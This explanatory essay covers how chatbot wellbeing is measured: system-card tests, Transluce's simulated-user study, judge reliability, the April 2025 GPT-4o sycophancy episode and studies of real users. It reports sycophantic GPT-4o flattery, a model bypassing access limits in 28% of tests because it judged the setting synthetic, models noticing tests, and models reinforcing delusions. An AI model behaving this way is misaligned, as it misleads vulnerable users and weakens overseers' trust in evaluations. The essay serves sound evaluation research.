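OpenAI applies stricter rules when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. For example, it trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counsellor or another trusted person.

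The tests for these rules cover six subjects: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI takes the cases from some of the hardest conversations in real use, and it tested Astra with its protections for teenagers switched on. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

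The smaller model that free users received a month later did worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported the October card's figures in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (roughly, "GPT-6 is free from today, refuses less and talks more", 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 0.927 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, so the failure rate rose from about 7% to 27%. 量子位 also lists declines on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

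OpenAI published the card on 7 October and began moving free users to GPT-6 Luna the next day. The 27% failure rate, like those on OpenAI's other hard cases, does not show how often the model fails in ordinary chats. But the new model did more often give the kind of reply the test is meant to catch, and OpenAI still released it. OpenAI did not state a pass mark, so outsiders can't say whether 0.734 was good enough.

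Also on 7 October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published its own tests of ChatGPT for Teens. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the group found safeguards that were not working as OpenAI had promised. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group gave the product that rating after it failed in five key areas.

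GPT-6 Luna's lower scores can hardly explain that rating, because free users did not yet have the model. They were still using GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.927. That score and the rating can both be right. OpenAI graded the model's replies to conversations it had chosen, after telling the system to treat the user as a teenager. Common Sense Media tested the product that families get, in which a safeguard can fail even if the underlying model would have answered well. Common Sense Media's kind of test is more useful to parents, while OpenAI's is more useful to an engineer comparing two models.

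### Anthropic's wellbeing tests

Anthropic's cards also have a section on child safety, but the tests in it mostly check whether the model would help someone exploit or abuse a child. Anthropic allows only adults to use its own chat app, claude.ai. Its mental health tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

For these tests, Anthropic reports separate results for the bare model, through the API, and for claude.ai with its system prompt, as the app's hidden instructions are called. The September 2026 card from Anthropic gives these results for Claude Fable 5.1:

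| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Disordered eating, single messages | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Child safety, single messages | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

The model handles almost any single message about suicide acceptably but passes only 60% of the conversations run without the app's instructions. One reason is that a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. If a model answered 95% of messages well and its mistakes were independent, it would complete about 60% of ten-reply conversations without a mistake. The conversations are also harder than single messages because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays a user with aims and tactics and can keep pressing.

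The margins of error are wide, about what a test of 45 to 50 independent conversations would produce if they are 95% confidence intervals. Fable 5.1's 60% is therefore not clearly better than the 54% of its predecessor Mythos 5, and its 94% in the app is not clearly worse than Fable 5's 100%. Anthropic described the overall performance as comparable. The gap between the API and the app is too large for the margins of error to explain.

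Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts, and their remarks are more informative than the percentages. The new model asked more often than Mythos 5 whether a person was having suicidal thoughts. It was less likely to suggest holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, which clinicians dispute. It also avoided promising that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. But it sometimes implied that self-harm is an effective way to cope by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and at times it agreed with people's fears about seeking help.

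Anthropic responded by changing the system prompt before launch. The new wording tells the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does. This was not the first time a test about distressed users had changed a product before release. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse, that updates to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem, and that it was working on a fix in training.

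This kind of fix reaches only the people who use Anthropic's app. Another company that builds a companion or tutoring app through the API starts with the model that scored 60% and has to write its own instructions. Anthropic encourages these companies to add comparable safeguards. Its card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model's mental health and child safety results as comparable to those of Opus 5. On the suicide and self-harm conversations, Opus 5 had scored 69% through the API and 90% in the app.

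For disordered eating, Anthropic publishes scores only for single messages, while its experts assess conversations. They found that the model was less likely than Mythos 5 to give calorie figures to people who described bingeing or purging. It still tended to calculate these figures for people who were restricting their food, mostly while trying to persuade them to eat more. It had also become more likely to comment on a user's health from a photograph of their body.

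Anthropic's mental health section has no separate score for emotional reliance. Its only mention of the subject is in the remarks on eating disorders, where the experts noted that the model less often promised to be always available or offered itself as a confidant. OpenAI reports a number for emotional reliance, so a reader can compare the two companies only by setting that number against Anthropic's one-sentence remark.

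### Transluce's independent evaluation

Because OpenAI and Anthropic use different scenarios, criteria and judges, nobody can rank their models from the cards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a common test on 31 August 2026. It covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

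Transluce wrote 157 simulated users, many of them difficult edge cases who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, about four for each pairing of user and model, and the conversations averaged about 20 messages. Automated judges checked the transcripts for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. According to Transluce, half of the behaviours have a well understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as a model's willingness to write fiction about suicide, are more exploratory.

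The newest models did far better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped connect the user with human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A rate of 36% is still high for a person who believes strangers are controlling his thoughts, and current models differ enough that the choice of chatbot matters.

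Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because the companies had removed them from their apps. This limitation probably exaggerates how much things have improved for ordinary users, since Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o more harmful through the API than in the app.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. A model asked to help with a farewell note to family may concentrate on writing a good note. Recent models would also still write stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user. A test made up only of open statements of intent would miss these problems, since the models now handle such statements well.

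Transluce also compared the API with the chat apps, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that, apart from the apps' banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 34-point gain on suicide and self-harm, although one model could improve a lot on one subject without much changing the overall result across three companies and many behaviours. Transluce also finished before Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic rewrote its system prompt after studying transcripts from its own tests, so the prompt may do better on those tests than on others.

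The banners complicate any claim about referrals, because testers who use the API never see them and those who grade only the model's words may not count them. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on separate research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to resources. Transluce found that referrals to human support had become more common, though they could still be too rare.

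### How far to trust simulated users and automated judges

Simulated users let researchers test a model without making people in a crisis talk to an untested one, and researchers can use the same 157 characters to test every new release. Transluce points out that this kind of controlled comparison is impossible with real people, because they never have the same conversation twice. But simulation provides no evidence of what happens to people after they talk to a model.

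OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which Transluce used to make its characters more realistic. Transluce has published the transcripts, the characters, the criteria and a dataset on real use, so other researchers can check how closely the characters resemble real users. Anthropic's cards describe how the company builds its simulated users, but the September card provides scores and summaries rather than a set of transcripts.

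A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI warned in its October card that its models increasingly did so, 量子位 reports. The warning concerned a different test, of whether models respect limits on their access. GPT-6 Sol got around those limits 28% of the time, and models often justified such actions on the grounds that the environment was synthetic. Their suspicion made their behaviour look worse than it might otherwise have been. With a simulated suicidal user, suspicion could easily make behaviour look better, if the model is more careful because it suspects it is being graded.

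The judges raise a harder problem, because even experts disagree about what to look for. When clinicians graded replies for OpenAI in 2025, they reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, two of them grading at random would agree 50% of the time. If they called only a fifth undesirable, random agreement would rise to 68%, and 71% would be barely better than guessing. OpenAI described the agreement as "fair".

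An automated judge can apply its criteria more consistently than two psychiatrists do, which makes scores repeatable, but the criteria may still be wrong. A model that scores 97% has met one written version of good practice, and a second clinician might have disagreed with the first on roughly a quarter of such replies. A panel's majority view is more reliable than any one member's, so this disagreement is a reason to have several clinicians set each criterion rather than to give up on grading.

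Judges' mistakes matter most when a model rarely fails. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad replies and fails 5% of good ones. A model that actually fails 30% of the time will appear to fail 30.5% of the time. One that actually fails 2% of the time will appear to fail 6.7% of the time, and most of those failures will be false alarms. A model that fails half as often, 1% of the time, will appear to fail 5.9% of the time, so the two will look almost the same. Many scores in the latest cards are above 95%, where knowing the judge's error rate would be most useful.

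Transluce checked its judges and simulated users with human labels, automated diagnostics and the data on real use. Other researchers are producing material that could serve the same purpose. *CounselBench*, developed with 100 mental health professionals, includes 2,000 expert evaluations of answers to mental health questions, and researchers can compare an automated judge's grades with them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) takes the mental health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, adds a review by clinicians, and uses judges from more than one AI company, so a developer's own model is not the only grader of its products.

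## Why a model's behaviour is not the same as its effect on a person

Even an automated judge that never made a mistake would grade only the model's replies. The man in the earlier example, who has stopped seeing his friends and talks to a chatbot every night, might get replies that every clinician approves of and still be lonelier six months later. He might also get a bad reply, ignore it and ring his sister.

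### Four things a card could report

| | What it covers | The man who talks to a chatbot every night | Where the figure would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model says or does | The chatbot suggests ringing a friend, or agrees that his friends aren't worth the trouble | Test conversations and a judge |
| Exposure | How much of that behaviour people meet | He talks to it for two hours a night, and it runs down his friends in one conversation out of five | Records of use |
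| Experience | How people find it | He rates the replies highly and looks forward to the evening | Ratings, surveys, return visits |
| Effect | What changes in their lives | After six months he sees his friends less often, or has gone back to them | Repeated surveys, with a comparison group |

The test scores in the previous section are behaviour measures, which grade what a model says or does with a real or simulated user. An effect measure records a change in people, such as whether they become more or less lonely. Companies routinely collect a lot of data on exposure and experience, but neither can replace an effect measure.

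A model can be more engaging and increase users' attachment without improving their wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. People at first found the relationship-seeking versions much more engaging than the distant ones. Over four weeks that advantage shrank. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more attachment than users of the distant ones, but their emotional and social health was no better.

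The name of a test can hide this distinction. Despite its title, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives each model a "flourishing profile" that describes the model, not a person who has used it.

### Frameworks for testing beyond the model

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, took from safety engineering a point that Arnold and colleagues had also made: safe parts can add up to an unsafe system. The team, all at Google DeepMind, proposed testing AI at three layers:

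- Capability: what the system and its components produce. For misinformation, this means how often the model makes false statements.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use the system. Do they believe the false statements, and does a warning label help?
- Systemic impact: what happens to society, the economy or the environment. Do people lose trust in the news media, for example?

Testers can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient", because how much harm a false statement does depends on who reads it and where. They collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the other two layers.

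The human interaction layer covers both whether people find a system usable and whether they come to rely on it too much. A company that ran only a satisfaction survey could therefore truthfully say it had tested human interaction. Separating experience from effect makes it clear whether the company also tested how the system affects people.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues for testing with people. It criticises the usual tests for looking at single replies, treating all users as alike, and measuring what a model produces rather than how it affects people. A judge can find manipulative language in a reply but can't tell from the text whether it changed the user's decision.

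Developers have partly addressed the problem of testing only single replies by running automated tests with simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues count such a test as interactive if the simulated user adapts realistically to the model.

To measure effects on people, Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers write down how they suspect a model's behaviour changes the user, then vary that behaviour and measure the change. For example, researchers might suspect that a very warm chatbot makes lonely users confide in it more and ring their friends less. They could assign people to a warmer or a cooler version and count how often each group rings their friends.

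These frameworks support the argument that scoring a model's replies cannot replace measuring its effects on people. The argument has three premises: a model's effect depends on who is using it, builds up over many conversations, and depends on what the person would otherwise have been doing. A score for replies captures little or none of this. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### Effects depend on the person

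Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, it scored them about 5, or "safe". Given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone poor, ill and isolated, it scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding personal details to the questions did not fully close the gap. The researchers had not validated the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The ratings are also predictions of harm rather than records of it.

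People also differ in what they tell a model and what they do with its answer. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a medical trial to see how much this matters. Given a complete case written by doctors, the models identified the right condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the models in conversation got it right 34% of the time, no better than people without them. Raman and colleagues broke the fall into steps:

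| Situation | Correct | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, one message | 95% | |
| Patients write the question, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients write the questions, several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

Tests with realistic questions and longer conversations could account for the first 31 points. The last 30 depend on what people decide after reading the answers, which tests of the model alone cannot measure. Raman and colleagues caution that the split comes from one trial and may not hold elsewhere.

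Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for real people even within a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people and finds the simulated ones too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Simulated users also can't show effects on a person's life after the test, such as losing touch with friends.

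Some replies are wrong whoever reads them, which is the best objection to separating behaviour from effect. A chatbot that tells a suicidal teenager how to tie a noose has failed even if the teenager doesn't act on the reply. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that ordinary tests can identify harmful content, and this is a good reason to publish behaviour scores and act on them without waiting for a study of how users were affected. But the objection applies only to replies that are bad for everyone. A warm, sympathetic message may comfort one lonely man and give another a reason to stay at home, and a judge who sees only the message cannot tell which effect it will have.

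### Effects build up over time

Ibrahim and colleagues call harms compositional when they come from a repeated pattern of replies that can each look harmless. For example, "I'm here whenever you need me" is a kind thing to say once, but hearing it every night for 200 nights may help persuade someone that he needs nobody else.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position*, a paper arguing for chatbots that serve users' long-term wellbeing, that slow effects are hard to train on as well as to test for. A thumbs-up reaches the company within seconds and is attached to a particular reply. The company may never learn that a user regrets a decision or has lost touch with his friends, and if it does, nobody can easily tell which of a thousand replies contributed. Training therefore favours replies that users approve of immediately.

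Developers can answer that effects on people take months to appear, while each version of a model lasts only weeks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. A six-month study of one version would end after that version had been replaced.

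This is a strong objection to requiring a long study before every release, but a weaker one to measuring effects at all. Kirk and colleagues needed only four weeks to detect growing attachment, and a company can follow the same users through several updates. A study of a retired model is still useful if it shows that a certain behaviour leads to a certain effect. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once experiments with people have confirmed such a link, a quick test of the behaviour can stand in for measuring the effect.

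Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, works out what that would require in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* The paper borrows from medicine, where researchers would often like to judge a drug by a quick measurement instead of waiting to see who survives. A blood marker may correlate with survival among patients, yet a drug that improves the marker may not help anyone live longer. Similarly, a judge's ratings may match clinicians' on every reply even though improvements in its scores predict nothing about users.

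A company needs a record of many past updates that shows how much each one changed the score and the outcome. If, across 30 updates to a chatbot, those that most improved its emotional reliance score also reduced users' loneliness the most, the company would have some reason to trust the score for a similar 31st update. If the two changes were unrelated, a rise in the score from 73% to 97% would give no information about loneliness.

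The record also has to be precise. In Schultzberg's worked example, differences in the score explain 60% of the true differences in outcome, but random error in both measurements makes the figure appear to be 24%. Correcting for this error does not always make a proxy usable. When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy, the link between proxy and outcome was so weak that the rule required a live test for every one.

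Even if a score has been shown to predict outcomes for users, it can stop predicting them. A company that no longer measures outcomes because it trusts the score won't have the data to notice. Schultzberg recommends still running a live test on some updates, chosen at random.

### Use displaces other things

A chatbot transcript doesn't show what the user would otherwise have done with that time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks, although most had used them mainly for practical tasks. Some took questions they would have asked the chatbot to relatives or colleagues instead. A judge who read all their earlier chatbot conversations could have approved of every answer without being able to tell that the users were missing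 conversations with other people.

Displacement isn't always harmful, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links heavier use of companion chatbots to less time with people and lower wellbeing, but it did not assign people to use them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to use one for ten minutes a day over three weeks and found no significant overall effect on social health. For the man in the example, the chatbot might replace a call to a friend or an evening of drinking alone. Because it could help or harm him, guessing the effect from the quality of the replies is especially unreliable.

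A developer might object that it controls its model's behaviour but not the rest of a user's life. If a chatbot disparages a user's friends, the developer can retrain it, but can't make those friends call. A behaviour score gives engineers something to fix, whereas a rise in loneliness among users could have many causes, most of them outside the company.

This is a fair point about blame and about what engineers can use day to day, but a developer controls more than the wording of replies. It also decides whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether the app sends notifications, and whether it suggests a break after a long session, as ChatGPT now does. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers can often still control interactions between a system and its surroundings. A company can also report a change among its users without accepting that its product caused the whole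 change, provided that it includes a comparison group so that readers can separate the product's contribution from other causes.

### From a billion users to an unknown number

The objections show that behaviour scores are worth having for their own sake. A calculation with invented rates shows how much a reader can learn from these scores about how many people a chatbot harms.

| Step | Invented rate | People per week |
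|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Show signs of serious distress | 0.5% of users | 5,000,000 |
| Get a poor response | 4% of those in distress | 200,000 |
| Come to harm because of it | Unknown | Unknown |

A company can estimate the rate of distress from its traffic, and the rate of poor responses by grading a sample of ordinary conversations rather than the hard cases used in the cards. But it can't tell from the conversations how often a poor response does harm. The number of people harmed each week would be 200 if one poor response in 1,000 does harm, and 20,000 if one in ten does. To find out, someone would have to follow people who received poor responses and compare them with similar people who did not.

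Suppose an update halves the rate of poor responses, from 4% to 2%, so that the number of people who get one falls from 200,000 to 100,000. The number of people harmed may not fall by half. If 1% of the original 200,000 were harmed, that is 2,000 people. The update might fix the 100,000 easier cases, in which only 0.2%, or 200 people, would have been harmed. The other 1,800 were among the difficult cases, which the update doesn't fix, so the number of people harmed falls by only 10%.

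The table also leaves out the 4.8 million people in distress who got a good response. If long-term use made 0.5% of them worse off, for example by displacing time with friends, that would be 24,000 people, more than the highest estimate above. If it helped 5% of them, 240,000 people would be better off. A table of failure rates would not include either effect, though either could matter more than the poor responses.

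### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a hard case because the company had checked both the model's behaviour and users' reactions, and the results looked good. It began releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it four days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as an extra reward in training, so the model learned to write replies like those users had approved of. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and probably made the problem worse.

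Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests, including its tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that staff called this version HH and that people who had it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

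Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model, HH, "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter the user. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI gave its good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

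Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious problems: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

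The episode strengthens the case for better behaviour tests. Sycophancy is a model behaviour, so a suitable test might have caught it before the launch, without months of following users. But the episode also warns against treating users' approval as evidence that a product is good for them. People who tried HH liked it, partly because OpenAI had trained it on what people liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

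OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give its testers' judgement more weight. It said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

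Most of these changes concern the model's behaviour, and long-term satisfaction still measures users' experience. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to measure what happens in users' lives, although it had already worked with MIT on a study of that kind. It also did not estimate how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users the update had harmed. OpenAI withdrew the update because of what the model said and how people reacted.

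Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the new model was safer, while some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

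## What studies of real users have found

On 21 March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint post on how ChatGPT affects its users. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* presents a four-week experiment and an analysis of millions of conversations. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities have studied real users in three ways. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different treatments by chance and compare the groups afterwards. In a log analysis, software classifies records of real conversations. In a survey, people answer questions about themselves.

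### Randomised trials

The MIT researchers had nearly 1,000 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also varied the subject. Some participants had personal conversations, for example about what they were grateful for, some discussed impersonal questions, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and some talked about whatever they liked. Participants reported how lonely they were, how much they socialised with real people, how emotionally dependent on the chatbot they felt, and whether their use of it had become a problem.

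Random assignment should make the groups about equally lonely at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the version they used. The engaging voice did not leave people worse off than the neutral voice or text did. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence and less problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially in heavy users, so looking for dependence only in emotional conversations will miss some of it.

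Other results from the same trial are weaker evidence. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but they chose how long to use it, and loneliness may be a cause of longer use as easily as a result of it. The same weakness affects the finding that linked voice use to better wellbeing when use was brief and worse outcomes when daily use was prolonged. OpenAI warns in the post that such links are not causal. It adds that the research covered only English conversations with people in the United States, and that changes in wellbeing may take longer than four weeks to appear.

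Everyone in the MIT trial used ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. To test that, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. It was small, though, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one found during the fortnight about 3% of the time. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better.

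*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of trials that measured ability instead of feelings, with 1,222 people doing tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while an AI was helping them. When they lost access to it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This is good evidence of an immediate effect. Liu and colleagues worry that the effect may accumulate with daily use, but trials this short can't show whether it does.

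### Conversation logs

Trials are too small to catch rare events. If one user in 2,000 develops a delusion, a trial of 1,000 people will probably include no cases. Logs cover far more people and record what users did rather than what they remember doing.

For its half of the March 2025 project, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, without staff reading them, and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group talked to it emotionally much of the time, and that group was more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI noted that effects on so few people may not show up in an average. If 1% of users became lonelier by a full point on a five-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.01.

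In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show certain signs in a given week. The estimate appears in its post on ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, which also includes the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
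| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. The numbers also cover only a single week. If different people show these signs in different weeks, the number of people who show them over a year is much higher.

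The first two rows are estimates of how many people turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. Many of them would have been ill or suicidal even if they had never used it, and the estimates can't show how many got worse because of the chatbot or how many it helped. But they provide one of the rates needed to estimate how many people a chatbot harms.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a paper analysing about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment", the loss of a person's independent judgement. By Anthropic's definition, Claude disempowers someone if the conversation makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from the values they actually hold, or leads them to act against their own values.

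Software first removed purely technical conversations, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of disempowerment, and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels. For example, when a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease, the rating for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

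Severe ratings were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild ratings were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential disempowerment, about 9.5%, while software development had almost none. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that, at the rates found for Claude, about 76,000 of every 100 million chatbot conversations a day would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

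These ratings measure risk rather than outcomes, because the logs don't show what users did after a conversation ended. Anthropic found some conversations in which people seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it or that the message "wasn't me". The logs don't show what happened to users who never came back, whether they regretted sending a message or their marriage improved.

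The rates are also per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If severe distortions of belief occurred at random, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of experiencing at least one in a year. If they cluster, a few users will have many and most will never have one. Clustering seems more likely, because Anthropic found that the pattern mostly involved users who repeatedly asked for guidance on emotionally charged decisions. Anthropic suggests studying users over time, which would show whether the distortions cluster.

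Anthropic also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than of others. Their approval fell below the usual level when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but stayed high when they seemed to have acted on false beliefs. This supports the lesson of the GPT-4o update that approval is a poor sign of benefit, though users who rate conversations may not be typical. Risky conversations became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic could not tell whether the users, their reasons for giving ratings or how they used Claude had changed.

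The findings of any log analysis depend on how it categorizes conversations. For an earlier study of emotional uses of Claude, Anthropic counted only personal exchanges in which people turned to Claude out of emotional or psychological need. That would exclude a man who asks Claude to check his tax return because he has fallen out with the brother who used to do it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this kind of exchange makes people lonelier.

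Outside researchers can seldom categorize real use differently because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a handful of labs hold most of the data. They must rely on analyses that are often designed around the labs' questions, or on public datasets that lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude data.

### Surveys and donated chats

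Researchers can ask users directly for their conversations instead of going through the companies. Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford did this for a paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published on 4 August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog essay about the paper, the team surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Hundreds of these users also donated their chats, totalling more than 400,000 messages.

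The survey had six questions on wellbeing, covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used the app for companionship scored lower (a coefficient of −0.48), and the link was stronger among those who used it intensively and those who confided in it more. People with few friends and relatives to talk to were somewhat more likely to use it for companionship. Light use for entertainment, productivity or curiosity was not linked to lower wellbeing.

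The figures don't establish SmarterArticles' conclusion that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction", making lonely people worse off. People in serious difficulty have more to confide and may have fewer people to confide in, so those who confide in chatbots would tend to be worse off even if the chatbots did no harm or helped a little. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no significant overall effect on social health, but ten minutes a day may be too little to cause the harm that hours of confiding could.

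Researchers can also compare the donated chats with what users told them. Only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, though slightly more than half described the chatbot with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the donated chats, more than 80% of sessions centred on emotional or social support. SmarterArticles infers that surveys may miss five-sixths of companionship use. But the 12% is a share of all participants, while the 80% is a share of sessions donated by only some of them, and one heavy user can donate dozens. The true undercount is probably smaller, but people's stated reasons are still an unreliable guide to how they use the app.

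People may be even less able to judge what a chatbot has done to them. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,025 Americans about AI's influence on their lives. Of these, 79% said it was positive overall and about 4% said it was negative. These answers are good evidence of how people feel about AI but weak evidence of its effects, because nobody can observe the life they would have had without it. For example, someone who gets help with a spreadsheet from a chatbot instead of a colleague might become lonelier as a result, but would probably not make the connection.

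### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

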